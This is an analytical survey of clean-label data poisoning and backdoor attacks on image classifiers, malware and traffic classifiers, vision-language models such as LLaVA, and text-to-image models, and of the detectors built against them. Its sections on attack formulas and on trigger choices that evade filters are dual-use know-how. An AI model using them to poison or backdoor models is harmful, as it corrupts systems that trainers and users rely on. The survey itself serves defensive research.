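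The accuracy figures suggest another cause. Against gradient matching at ε = 8, Deep k-NN removed 205 images, or 0.4% of the data, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images could hardly have lowered accuracy by five points. The filtered models were probably trained under somewhat different conditions from the undefended ones, which may also have weakened the attack.

Training conditions can have effects of that size. Yang and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded nearly twice as often against undefended models trained for 200 epochs as against those trained for 40. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 88% to 19% when the victim model was trained with a more common optimizer and on randomly cropped and flipped images.

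Han and colleagues don't report a control retrained under the same conditions without filtering, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from removing poisons. The same uncertainty affects SAGE's success rates for gradient matching, because its models also lost about five points of accuracy, but it doesn't affect the number of poisons SAGE found.

### Why Deep k-NN found so few

Deep k-NN caught nearly every poison in the original tests by Peri and colleagues. It did worse in tests by Han and colleagues, but not because the poisons outvoted the clean images. Han's team set *k* to 5,000, the size of a class, and a vote that large should withstand many more than 500 poisons if these lie among images of their true class.

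More likely, many of the poisons never reached the other class. Peri and colleagues screened collisions that contained a faint copy of the target and had no fixed pixel limit, and they counted only sets of poisons that had worked. Han and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change and counted failed trials too. Without a defense, their collisions succeeded at most 35% of the time, so in many trials the poisons probably stayed near their own class. As the pixel limit ε rose from 8 to 22, the average number of poisons found rose from 34 to 115 for collisions and from 65 to 219 for Bullseye Polytope, as expected if a higher limit lets more poisons reach the other class.

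The Bullseye Polytope result is harder to explain, because the attack succeeded in at least 95% of trials and Deep k-NN still found fewer than half of its poisons. The attack is designed to bring only the average of the poisons' vectors to the target, so individual poisons can remain among their own class. With *k* = 5,000, the vote nearly amounts to a test of which whole class is nearer, so a poison that has moved only partway to the target can go undetected.

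The network that supplied the features may also partly explain the result. Han and colleagues don't say which network it was, but Deep k-NN removed an average of 186 to 188 clean images in each of the nine settings, so the features probably came from one fixed network that had not trained on the poisons. If the attacker used a different extractor, many poisons would have looked normal in that network's feature space, as the dilemma predicts.

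For gradient matching, low recall is no surprise, since these poisons don't need to approach images of another class.

### What the verified examples cost

SAGE uses two verified poisons, which the other methods don't have. From these, the defender knows that an attack has taken place and, because the poisons' labels are intact, which class is the base class. A defender with this knowledge could also have restricted Deep k-NN or EPIC to that class, which would have spared the clean images in the other nine. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of the verified examples and the scoring rule.

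When poisons are 1% of the data, an inspector who recognized every one would need to look at about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who matched the annotators' rates on correctly labeled poisons in the study by Zeng and colleagues would need to look at more than 1,400, and would also flag about 130 clean images. Quick visual inspection is not enough, so Han and colleagues have in mind a forensic expert, perhaps one who is investigating an incident. Methods that start from a target the model has already misclassified could also supply the first poisons.

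The spread of the verified clean images across classes matters more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 180 to 220 for a balanced set. It also needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find most of the remaining poisons. If the verified set has no clean deer, for example, a deer may resemble a poisoned frog more than anything else in the set. A balanced set grows with the number of classes, so a dataset with 200 classes would need 400 verified clean images at two per class.

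Han and colleagues assume that the images verified as clean contain no poisons, and they did not test what happens when some do. In the worked example, suppose that one of the two "clean" frogs is a poison with a similarity of 0.8 to the candidate. The candidate's score then falls from 0.93 to 0.65. If both frogs are such poisons, the score falls just below 0.5 and the candidate stays. If a tenth of the base class is poisoned and the inspector notices nothing, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two randomly chosen frogs is a poison.

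### Weaker results and untested attackers

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where Han and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope against a VGG-16 network trained from scratch. SAGE removed 187 images, including 126 of the 250 poisons, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. It still found more poisons than Deep k-NN (78), EPIC (87) or Meta-Sift (about three).

The success rates in this test are especially uncertain. After Meta-Sift, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, more often than without a defense. After EPIC, it succeeded 30% of the time, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported that in ten trials EPIC cut the success rate of the same kind of attack on Tiny ImageNet from 40% to zero. Accuracy again fell by more than the lost data can explain, from 61.5% to 55.8% after Deep k-NN removed 220 of 100,000 images.

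Han and colleagues note that an extractor trained on CIFAR-100 may not separate poisons from clean images in fields such as medical imaging. They also did not test an attacker who knows about SAGE. This attacker could add a term to the search for poisons that makes them resemble clean images in SAGE's feature space. The attacker wouldn't know the extractor's weights or which images the expert will verify, but could train a similar network as a stand-in because CIFAR-100 is public. It is unknown whether poisons that evade the stand-in would also evade the real extractor, but there is some reason for doubt because collisions transfer poorly between networks.

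An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, so that two verified examples no longer represent the rest. This would work without knowledge of the extractor or the verified set. Han and colleagues expect it to make each poison less effective, but they have not measured by how much.

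## Are clean-label poisons that carry a trigger easier to find?

They can be, because the poisons share the trigger. Gradient-matching poisons may all move in different directions, since only the sum of their gradients matters. If an attacker instead stamps the same small square on 500 frog photographs and the network learns to respond to it, all 500 feature vectors shift in the same direction. Shifting a tenth of a class by 5*s* in one direction adds 2.25*s*² to the variance in that direction, which should be enough for activation clustering and spectral signatures to detect the poisons.

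A correct label makes the network less likely to learn the trigger, because it can classify a real frog without using the square. If the network doesn't learn the trigger, a detector has little to find, but the attack also fails. The attacker therefore has to make the network learn the trigger, and how they do this affects what a detector can find.

### Making the frogs hard to recognize

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried simply adding a black-and-white pattern to the corner of CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the base class. Even with 1,250 of the class's 5,000 images marked, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. When the marked images had wrong labels, about 75 were enough for a very effective attack.

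Their solution was to alter each image before adding the pattern, so that a network would struggle to recognize it. Using a separately trained network with weights θ, they searched for the altered image *x*′ that solves

maximize *L*(*x*′, *y*_b; θ), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ 300

The limit applies to the length of the whole change across all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical value moves by about five levels out of 255. A person still sees a frog, but the network detects features of another class. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also tried an image generator that moved each picture a fifth of the way toward one from another class. This worked less well, perhaps because it blurred the images instead of adding misleading features.

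The network came to depend on the pattern. Its loss on the poisons was about the same as on clean images, and often much lower. When Turner and colleagues removed the pattern from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. These poisons resemble mislabeled backdoor images, because the network treats the picture itself as another class and only the trigger accounts for the label. They should therefore separate from their class more than most correctly labeled poisons do.

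The alteration may also let a label check find label-consistent poisons. To test a simple filter on mislabeled poisons, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 others, 100 of them poisons, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisons, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Label-consistent poisons are made to have a high loss on an independent network, so such a filter might rank them as suspicious too. The alterations also carry over between networks better than collisions do. Poisons made with a different architecture and a different dataset still worked, though less well.

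An attacker can make the trigger fainter. Turner and colleagues changed the pixels under the pattern by only 16 levels and repeated the pattern in all four corners, because random cropping and flipping had made a pattern in one corner ineffective. The attack then needed at least 300 poisons, which gives a detector more examples to find. But the attacker can use a stronger pattern at test time. When the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern almost always worked.

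### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash proposed a hidden-trigger backdoor in 2020. The attacker keeps the trigger secret until test time, as the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes. The attacker stamps the trigger, a square, on airplane photographs but leaves these out of the training data. The attacker then alters frog photographs so that their feature vectors land close to those of the stamped airplanes. Someone inspecting the training data sees frogs with correct labels and no square.

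These poisons are feature collisions with many targets instead of one, and they have the same weakness. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) found in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that the attack succeeded about 1% of the time or less when the victim trained all layers. If the victim instead freezes the attacker's extractor, a neighbor-label test should have a good chance of finding the poisons, provided the airplanes stamped with the trigger still lie among ordinary airplanes.

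Sleeper Agent replaces the collision with gradient matching. The attacker averages the gradients of many stamped airplane images under the label "frog" and alters real frog images so that their gradients point the same way. In the same tests, it succeeded 63% and 51% of the time with two different triggers. EPIC, which removes images with isolated gradients, stopped most of these attacks in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

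Dao and colleagues adapted both attacks to physical triggers such as sunglasses or a tennis ball. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can't edit its pictures, but can put on sunglasses. Their feature-matching version minimizes

‖average of *h*(triggered images) − average of *h*(poisons)‖²

This attack differs from the hidden-trigger attack much as Bullseye Polytope differs from a plain collision, because only the averages have to match. The gradient-matching version retrains the attacker's network as the poisons change and uses snapshots from different stages of its training.

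They poisoned 10% of one class at ε = 16, about 30 images, less than 0.3% of the training data. The table shows attack success on photographs containing the real object. In the column for mislabeled photographs, the attacker added photographs like these directly to the training data with the wrong label.

| Trigger and training | Label-consistent | Mislabeled photographs | Feature matching | Gradient matching |
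|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, frozen extractor | 1.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| Sunglasses, all layers | 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Tennis ball, frozen extractor | 0.5% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 0.9% | 73.0% | 59.2% | 75.3% |

Dao and colleagues ran 15 defenses against their attacks, and most failed. One method that repairs the model after training worked well. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE found some of the poisons but often flagged many clean images as well. Spectral filters can therefore detect some poisons even when the labels are correct and the trigger object appears in none of the poisons. A likely reason is that the alterations all encode the same object. When Dao and colleagues magnified them, the outline of the sunglasses was visible. The poisons also made up a tenth of their class, and the filters' performance depends on that share.

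Finding only some of the poisons may still help. With the tennis ball trigger, gradient matching succeeded 65% of the time when 10% of the class was poisoned, 39% at 5% and 17% at 2.5%. These rates come from separate attacks, each made with the stated number of poisons, so they are only a rough guide to what happens after a filter removes half the poisons from one attack.

Poisons made on one network almost never worked on a different architecture. Making them on four architectures at once raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of the four and to 37% on the other. This may also make the poisons easier to detect, because an alteration that affects many networks is more likely to affect whichever network the defender uses for screening.

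### Optimizing the trigger or choosing the images

*Narcissus* (2023) reports that most clean-label backdoors depend heavily on access to the whole training set, and presents an attack that doesn't need it. The attacker trains a surrogate model on a public dataset with the base class added, then searches for one pattern that pushes any image strongly toward that class. If the class is "frog", the pattern concentrates features that networks associate with frogs, so a victim's model trained on frog images carrying the pattern learns it readily.

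Wicked Oddities uses an ordinary trigger but selects which images carry it, because some images contribute much more to the attack than others. Han and colleagues tested it with three triggers: a small patch (BadNets), a faint overlaid picture (Blended) and faint stripes (SIG).

They poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 500 images, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. They measured attack success by adding the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the base class. Each cell shows attack success followed by clean accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

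| Defense | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 94% / 95% | 94% / 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% / 90% | 89% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 94% / 94% |
| SPECTRE | 12% / 90% | 90% / 94% | 56% / 94% | 76% / 94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% / 91% | 81% / 95% | 57% / 94% | 76% / 95% |
| FLARE | 5% / 54% | 7% / 55% | 10% / 46% | 7% / 49% |
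| SAGE | 13% / 93% | 27% / 95% | 46% / 95% | 34% / 94% |

Confusion Training adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The random labels keep the network from learning ordinary images properly, so the images it still fits well are probably poisons. FLARE collects unusual activations from all hidden layers, splits the data into two clusters and removes the more stable one.

Clustering works against some clean-label poisons. Activation clustering, one of the oldest detectors, stopped Narcissus more effectively than SAGE did, even though SAGE had two verified poisons to compare with, but it lowered accuracy by five points. It did not help against the three Wicked attacks. Accuracy and attack success both stayed about the same as with no defense, which suggests that it removed few images, poisoned or clean.

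All four attacks used correct labels and the same number of poisons, so neither can explain the difference, and the trigger is a more likely cause. A pattern optimized to produce a strong response should move the poisons' features far in the same direction, while a network may respond no more strongly than necessary to a patch or faint stripes. This explanation is a guess, because Han and colleagues don't report distances or removal counts for these tests. SPECTRE rescales the features so that ordinary variation within a class no longer hides a small shift. It weakened Wicked-Blended considerably, while activation clustering had no effect, so the features of those poisons apparently did differ from those of clean images.

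FLARE's low attack success says little about whether it recognizes poisons, because its models misclassified about half of all ordinary images.

More attacks succeeded against SAGE here than in the triggerless tests on CIFAR-10, where attack success never exceeded 5%. That doesn't necessarily mean SAGE found fewer poisons, because a backdoor can work with only a few. If a filter removes 85% of 500 poisons, 75 remain. With 75, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Bullseye Polytope, by contrast, appears to need about 90% of its poisons to stay in place. A trigger may therefore make an attack harder to stop even if it also makes the poisons easier to find.

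### Suspiciously easy images

Once a network has learned a trigger, it can very easily classify the poisons that carry it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a defense that gives every training image two scores, CLIP's loss on the image's label and the loss of the suspect model after five epochs of training on the suspect data.

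The defense ranks all images by their loss under CLIP and by their loss under the suspect model. It flags an image if its CLIP loss is among the highest or its model loss is among the lowest. A high CLIP loss suggests that the label is wrong, so it is of little use for finding an altered frog labeled "frog", which CLIP would presumably also classify as a frog. Clean-label poisons show up through their low loss under the suspect model, because the trigger makes that model unusually confident.

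It retrains the model to fit the images that look clean. It keeps the suspect images in training, but trains the model to stop predicting their given labels and match CLIP's predictions instead. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy, as before, for three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast, and DBD first trains a feature extractor without labels.

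| Defense | Label-consistent | SIG | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 93.4% | 93.9% / 93.6% | 95.9% / 93.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 5.2% / 82.1% | 0.4% / 88.2% | 2.4% / 88.2% |
| DBD | 98.3% / 92.3% | 97.5% / 89.2% | 57.8% / 92.1% |
| CLIP-guided | 0.0% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 93.3% | 0.1% / 93.6% |

DBD is designed to keep wrong labels from shaping the features, which gives it no advantage when the labels are right. Both methods that look for easy images did much better. Turner and colleagues found that their poisons often had a lower loss than clean images, which also supports looking for easy images.

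These success rates don't measure how many poisons the method found. Many clean images also have low loss. If the defense marked the 5% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest loss, it would mark 2,500 images, and in an attack with 500 poisons, at least 2,000 of those would be clean. The defense can tolerate marking clean images because it keeps training on the suspect images with CLIP's guidance. It may also tolerate missing some poisons, if unlearning the trigger on the others is enough.

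Xu, Yang and colleagues did not include Narcissus or Wicked Oddities among their 11 attacks. Low loss was also an unreliable sign of poisoning in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, where choosing images by early loss did no better than chance on BadNets. There is less reason to expect low loss from hidden-trigger or Sleeper Agent poisons, because they contain no trigger for the network to recognize.

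In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine gradients with respect to a network's activations, which are the directions of change in an image's internal representation that would alter the loss fastest. A backdoored network can map poisons and clean images of the base class to similar activations, which makes them hard to separate by position, but their gradients can still point in different directions.

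The method first trains a network on the suspect data and computes these directions for every class. It then picks out the base class, where the directions are much more spread out than in a clean class. Finally, it separates the poisons from the clean images within that class. Yuan and colleagues report that it detects poisons better than activation-based methods across various triggers and poisoning rates.

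The method is based on the observation that poisons and clean images with the same label look very different but produce similar activations. This description fits airplanes labeled "frog" better than slightly altered frogs. Label-consistent poisons may still fit it, because to a network they resemble another class. For the other clean-label designs, the difference in direction would have to come from the trigger alone.

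### Network traffic and malware

Clean-label backdoors are well suited to attacking security software, since outsiders supply much of the data and someone else labels it. An attacker adds a trigger to harmless samples, which keep their correct label "benign". Malicious samples with the same trigger then pass as benign. The data are usually measured quantities instead of images, and the classifier is often a set of decision trees, which has no learned feature space to inspect.

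In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues studied a classifier that recognizes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from its traffic. They first tried the standard detectors on a small neural network. Spectral signatures did no better than chance. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the 1,000 samples the method removed included an average of 4.8 poisons, and at 5% they included 54. Activation clustering never identified the poisons. The clusters it flagged as suspicious contained 20 to 100 points, while the data contained up to about 7,000 poisons.

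Their own defense clusters the data by density, using only the features that matter most to the classifier. An effective trigger probably uses those features, so the poisons should be close together in that feature space.

1. Train a decision tree and keep the four features it relies on most, out of about 1,100.
2. Group the benign-labeled samples with OPTICS, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and determines the number of groups itself.
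3. Treat the largest group as clean, and train a classifier on it together with the malicious samples.
4. Measure this classifier's loss on each remaining group, add the groups with the lowest loss to the clean data, and retrain.
5. Stop when 80% of the groups count as clean. Delete the rest, or overwrite their most important features with values from the clean data.

When the classifier was made of decision trees and the trigger was conspicuous, deletion cut attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the classifier's own task, was 86–97%. Overwriting kept F1 at 91% or more but let up to 11% of attacks succeed.

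The defense did worse in two other tests. When the trigger imitated the natural relationships between traffic features, the defense treated 31% to 65% of the poisons as clean, though this trigger also made the attack less effective. With a neural network and the conspicuous trigger, it treated 11% to 32% as clean, and F1 was only 46% to 65%. An attacker could also try to place poisons in the largest group, which the defense treats as clean from the start. Severi and colleagues expect this to be difficult without weakening the attack, but they are not certain.

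An attacker also has to choose between a strong trigger and an inconspicuous one. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, studied this choice on two collections of features extracted from Windows programs, with 1% of the data poisoned. For each collection, they kept the same 17 or 19 trigger features and changed only their values.

They screened the data with Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. They set it to flag 2% of the data, so flagging points at random would catch about 2% of the poisons. The table gives results for the 2018 and 2024 collections. Attack success was measured on models trained without screening.

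| Values in the trigger | Attack success, 2018 / 2024 | Poisons found, 2018 / 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest observed values | 98% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% / 93% | 6% / 29% |
| Values with little influence that often occur together | 79% / 99% | 1% / 10% |
| Values from typical benign programs | 43% / 67% | 0% / 0% |

Rare values make an excellent trigger, but every poison then carries the same conspicuous combination. The filter can't detect a trigger made of values from typical programs, though such a trigger is weaker. The rows between these two should worry a defender more, because the attack loses little or no success and evades most of the detection. In the third row, the filter did no better than chance on the 2018 data.

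Spectral signatures, applied to 32 selected features, showed the same pattern. The method found 59% to 98% of the poisons for the rarest values and one other aggressive choice, but at most 10% for the two middle rows. HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, found more of the poisons in the middle rows (27% to 44%) and 64% to 77% of the conspicuous ones.

The choice of programs to poison also mattered, as it did in Wicked Oddities. In the results above, the attacker chose benign programs that resembled malware. When the attacker chose programs at random and used the rarest values, the success rate on the 2024 data was only 16%, but Isolation Forest still found every poison. Choosing programs that resembled malware therefore strengthened the attack without making it easier to detect.

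Utomo and colleagues changed only the extracted features, not the programs. A real attacker would have to build programs that still run and produce those feature values, which may rule out some of the combinations that are hardest to detect.

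## Can collisions be found in image-and-text training data?

In the attacks described so far, every training example has one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "benign". Image-and-text models instead train on images paired with captions. A caption is correct if it describes what a person sees, so a clean-label poison here is an image that fits its caption but has the features of a different concept. For example, an image of a dog might have the caption "a dog on a beach", while the model's *image encoder*, which turns images into features, places the image near images of cats.

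### The same collision, used in two directions

Vision-language models answer questions about images in writing. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned one so that it mistook a car's "check engine" light for its "low fuel" light. They altered pictures of the low fuel light by solving

minimize ‖*F*(*x*_p) − *F*(*x*_o)‖, subject to |*x*_p − *x*_d| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here *F* is the image encoder, *x*_d is a picture of the low fuel light, *x*_o is a picture of the check engine light, and *x*_p is the poison. This is the same as the pixel-limited classifier collision, with *x*_o as the target and *x*_d as the base image. The limit ε was 8.

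Writing captions takes more work than assigning class labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues had one model describe each original picture and a second model rewrite the description so that it clearly named the low fuel light. A reader who compares the poisoned picture with its caption finds nothing wrong.

They added the poisons to 3,500 clean pairs and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a public vision-language model, with its image encoder frozen. With 50 poisons, the model gave the wrong meaning for the warning light more than 80% of the time. In another test, 50 poisons made it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time. Both rates are for photographs the attacker had not used. A classifier collision usually affects one chosen photograph, but these poisons collide with many pictures of the same concept, so the error spreads to the whole concept.

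The attack can also change how a model describes something, for instance by making it call junk food healthy. Xu, Yao and colleagues trained a model to describe video games as good for children's physical health, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the unpoisoned model already did so for about half of the pictures.

Nightshade is a tool that poisons text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. The user starts with a picture *x* of one concept, such as a dog. Nightshade generates a picture *x*_a of an unrelated concept, such as a cat, and looks for a change δ that solves

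minimize *D*(*F*(*x* + δ), *F*(*x*_a)), subject to ‖δ‖_perceptual ≤ ε

*D* measures distance between features. The limit applies to how visible the change is to a person, instead of to each pixel separately.

The formula for these poisons is again a collision, but the victim is a text-to-image model, which learns to produce features from words instead of assigning words to features as a classifier or vision-language model does. After training on these poisons, the model draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

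| | Classifier collision | Shadowcast | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person sees, and the label or caption | Frog | Low fuel light | Dog |
| What the features match | One airplane photograph | Various pictures of the check engine light | Generated picture of a cat |
| What the model learns | Airplane features mean "frog" | Engine-light features mean "low fuel" | "Dog" means cat features |
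| Resulting error | That airplane becomes a frog | New pictures of the engine light get the wrong description | Requests for a dog produce a cat |

The damage also spreads to related words. Poisoning "dog" can degrade pictures of wolves and puppies, because the model represents these concepts similarly. Martin and colleagues add that a few dozen poisons can bias a concept, since many concepts have relatively few images even in large datasets.

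### Checking whether image and caption agree

A neighbor-label test takes a majority vote among the class labels of nearby examples. Captions can't be counted this way because two captions for similar pictures may share hardly any words. The closest substitute is to check whether an image matches its caption, usually with a model such as CLIP that places images and text in one feature space.

Nightshade tested a filter that discards pairs whose image and caption don't agree. While discarding about a tenth of the clean pairs, the filter caught about nine in ten poisons with plainly wrong captions, but fewer than half of the Nightshade poisons. An altered dog picture apparently still registered as a dog in the filter's network, because the alteration was made for the features of a text-to-image model. Those features preserve the fine detail needed to reproduce a picture, while an agreement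 model's features mainly represent what the picture shows. Independent networks have the same problem with altered frogs, since the caption looks right if the collision doesn't carry over.

A filter on training loss did about as well. A dog caption paired with cat features should have a high loss under a model that has learned what dogs look like, but many odd clean pairs in web data also have a high loss. Either filter reduced attack success by only a few percentage points.

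Because poisons are rare, nearly everything such a filter discards is clean. If a million pairs included 500 poisons, the filter would have to discard about 100,000 pairs to catch half of them, and the remaining 250 poisons might still be enough for the attack to work.

The developers also considered watching for a sudden increase in captions about one concept, but natural differences between samples of web data were much larger than the increase the poisons caused. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones didn't help much either, because the captioning model usually produced "dog" again.

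An agreement test should work better if it uses the same features that the poison targets. For Shadowcast, a defender could ask the original LLaVA-1.5 to describe every new training image before fine-tuning. Because the encoder stays frozen, a poison that collides in its feature space should already look like a check engine light to the original model, and the description would contradict the caption. Comparing captions among an image's nearest neighbors might also work, but only if the data contain enough honestly captioned pictures of the check engine light. In a small fine-tuning set with no such pictures, the captions of the 50 poisons would mostly agree with one another. Nobody has reported testing either idea on these poisons, and Xu, Yao and colleagues did not explore defenses.

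A model trainer may be able to weaken the collision without finding it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) replaces a text-to-image model's image encoder with one that is less sensitive to small changes. When the modified model was fine-tuned on 10,000 images, attack success was low at every share of Nightshade poisons tested. This result is consistent with the attack depending on the encoder, but the method doesn't identify poisoned images.

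### Recognizing the alteration

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most accurate detector of Nightshade images, a network trained to recognize the alteration itself without using captions. Because Nightshade and similar tools are public, anyone can use them to generate as many training examples as necessary, whereas SAGE requires an expert to find a few poisons first.

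Martin and colleagues explain the procedure:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and builds an output from the compressed version, learns to ignore the picture's content and output only the alteration.
2. LightShed measures the Shannon entropy of this output, which is low if nearly all values are the same and higher if they vary.
3. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the image.
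4. It subtracts the reconstructed alteration to produce a cleaned image.

An output of all zeros has an entropy of 0 bits, while one with four equally common values has 2 bits. The threshold therefore separates a nearly blank output from one that contains a pattern.

LightShed found 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean images in the test. The Nightshade images were real clean-label poisons with no visible trigger, so this is direct evidence that such poisons can be found. However, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% could easily go unseen in a test of a few thousand images, and would produce about 40,000 false alarms in a web-scale collection of 400 million.

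Foerster and colleagues also report that a single model can recognize several tools, including Glaze, which hides an artist's style. That differs from recognizing a tool the model has never seen. According to its project page, LightShed detects known techniques from publicly available examples. If an attacker writes a new tool and keeps it private, the defender has no examples to train on, and the published detection rates for Nightshade don't indicate how many of the new tool's poisons LightShed would find. Shadowcast would be a useful test because it uses a similar collision but a different encoder and a different kind of limit on changes to the image.

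Martin and colleagues examined a detector of this kind to see why it works. Its feature space still grouped images mainly by content and, within those groups, by protection tool. The alterations were regular and followed the shapes in the picture, unlike random noise. Applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other made an image easier to detect. An alteration can therefore leave a recognizable pattern in a network that still groups the image with others of the same content. Because this feature space belongs to the detector, the result doesn't rule out a collision in the text-to-image model.

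### Isolated images in CLIP's training data

Other detectors look for places in feature space where images are unusually far apart or close together. They need neither classes nor known examples of the attack.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector on CLIP models trained on poisoned data. CLIP learns by *contrastive learning*, which moves an image's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. For each image, the detector draws a random sample of 2,048 image-caption pairs and finds the image's 16 nearest neighbors among the sampled images and captions.

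One of its scores, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares distances. Write *r*(*q*) for the distance from a point *q* to its *k*th nearest neighbor. The score is the average of

*r*(*q*) / *r*(*o*)

over the *k* neighbors *o*. If *r*(*q*) is 6, half of the neighbors have a value of 2 and the other half have 3, the score is 2.5. The image lies in a much emptier place than its neighbors do, so it is suspect.

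Most of the attacks in these tests add a visible trigger to images and change the captions to "banana". In the clean-label version, the attacker puts a small black-and-white patch only on images whose captions already mention bananas. Neither version involves a collision. The table shows how often SLOF ranked a random poison above a random clean image; random guessing would score 50%. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are image encoder designs, and CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps are collections of captioned web images.

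| Attack | ResNet-50, CC3M | ViT-B/16, CC3M | ResNet-50, CC12M | ResNet-50, RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, changed captions | 99.9% | 96.4% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Faint overlaid picture, changed captions | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Patch, correct captions | 97.1% | 71.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |

The poisons with correct captions were the hardest to find in every column. To catch 95% of them with ResNet-50 on CC3M, a defender would have to flag 11% of the clean images, compared with 0.25% for the patch with changed captions. The figure was 79% with ViT-B/16, but the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that model and may have left a weaker trace.

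Filtering still stopped the clean-label attack on ResNet-50. Huang, Erfani and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M with the highest scores on a related measure and retrained. Attack success fell from 95% to zero, and ImageNet accuracy only from 17.1% to 16.7%. The detection rates above suggest that roughly 100 of about 1,600 poisons remained, apparently too few for the attack to work.

Many of the outliers were useless anyway, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available, so accuracy hardly fell. The detector also flagged nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appear 798 times with the same caption. A pattern recovered from them worked as a trigger in a CLIP model that other researchers had published. Nobody is known to have planted this trigger, so an outlier in web data may be harmful without being an attack.

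### Crowded images, and why collisions may look ordinary

*DIFT*, a method Zhu, Jin and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026, uses the opposite sign and treats images as suspect when their neighbors are unusually close. The networks learn from images alone, by making differently cropped or recolored copies of the same picture similar in feature space. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the base class. These poisons resemble clean-label backdoors because there are no labels or captions to falsify, but the tests include no collisions.

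DIFT picks the images in the densest regions of representation space and compares them with ten verified clean images per class. Ordinary images lie near the verified images of some class, while the group of poisons lies far from all of them. DIFT then adds other images that resemble the suspected poisons and trains the network to push the whole group apart. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, attack success fell from 99% to 2% with one common training method, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

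Much of that drop came from the repair step, since the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time without it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also measured detection directly and reported high recall after adding the similar images.

The two methods disagree largely because DIFT searches all the training data for neighbors, while the CLIP detector searches a sample of 2,048 pairs. A shared trigger gathers poisons into a tight group away from clean images, so DIFT finds hundreds of other poisons near each one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the CLIP detector's sample usually contains no other poison, so a poison's nearest neighbors are distant clean images. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues raised the rate to 10%, a sample contained about 205 poisons and SLOF's score fell to 63%. Raising *k* from 16 to 256 restored it to nearly 100%, much as a larger *k* lets a neighbor vote withstand more poisons.

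A collision need not leave a poison isolated or unusually crowded. Shadowcast matches its poisons to various pictures of the check engine light, so the poisons' vectors should be about as spread out as those of the pictures. If the data contain many ordinary pictures of the light, a poison among them would not stand out in either way. It would also lie close to verified clean images of the light, and DIFT treats images as clean for that reason. Density tests may work better when the imitated concept is rare in the data, but their published results don't cover this case.

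### When the poisoner is an artist

Words such as "attacker" and "poison" reflect the viewpoint of whoever trains the model. Many people who use Nightshade are artists who alter their own pictures to discourage companies from training on them without permission. Nightshade and Glaze together had more than 8.8 million downloads by 2025, according to the LightShed project page. Whether such training needs permission is disputed, and Getty Images, Disney and Universal have all sued companies that make image generators.

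A detector mainly helps the trainer, and its effect on the artist depends on what the trainer does with the flagged images. The artist's work stays out of the model if the trainer discards them, but the protection fails if the trainer removes the alteration and uses the pictures anyway. LightShed allows either, and its developers describe it as an attack on protection tools. They release the code only for research, on request. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said the aim was to show artists that they were still at risk and to help develop better protection.

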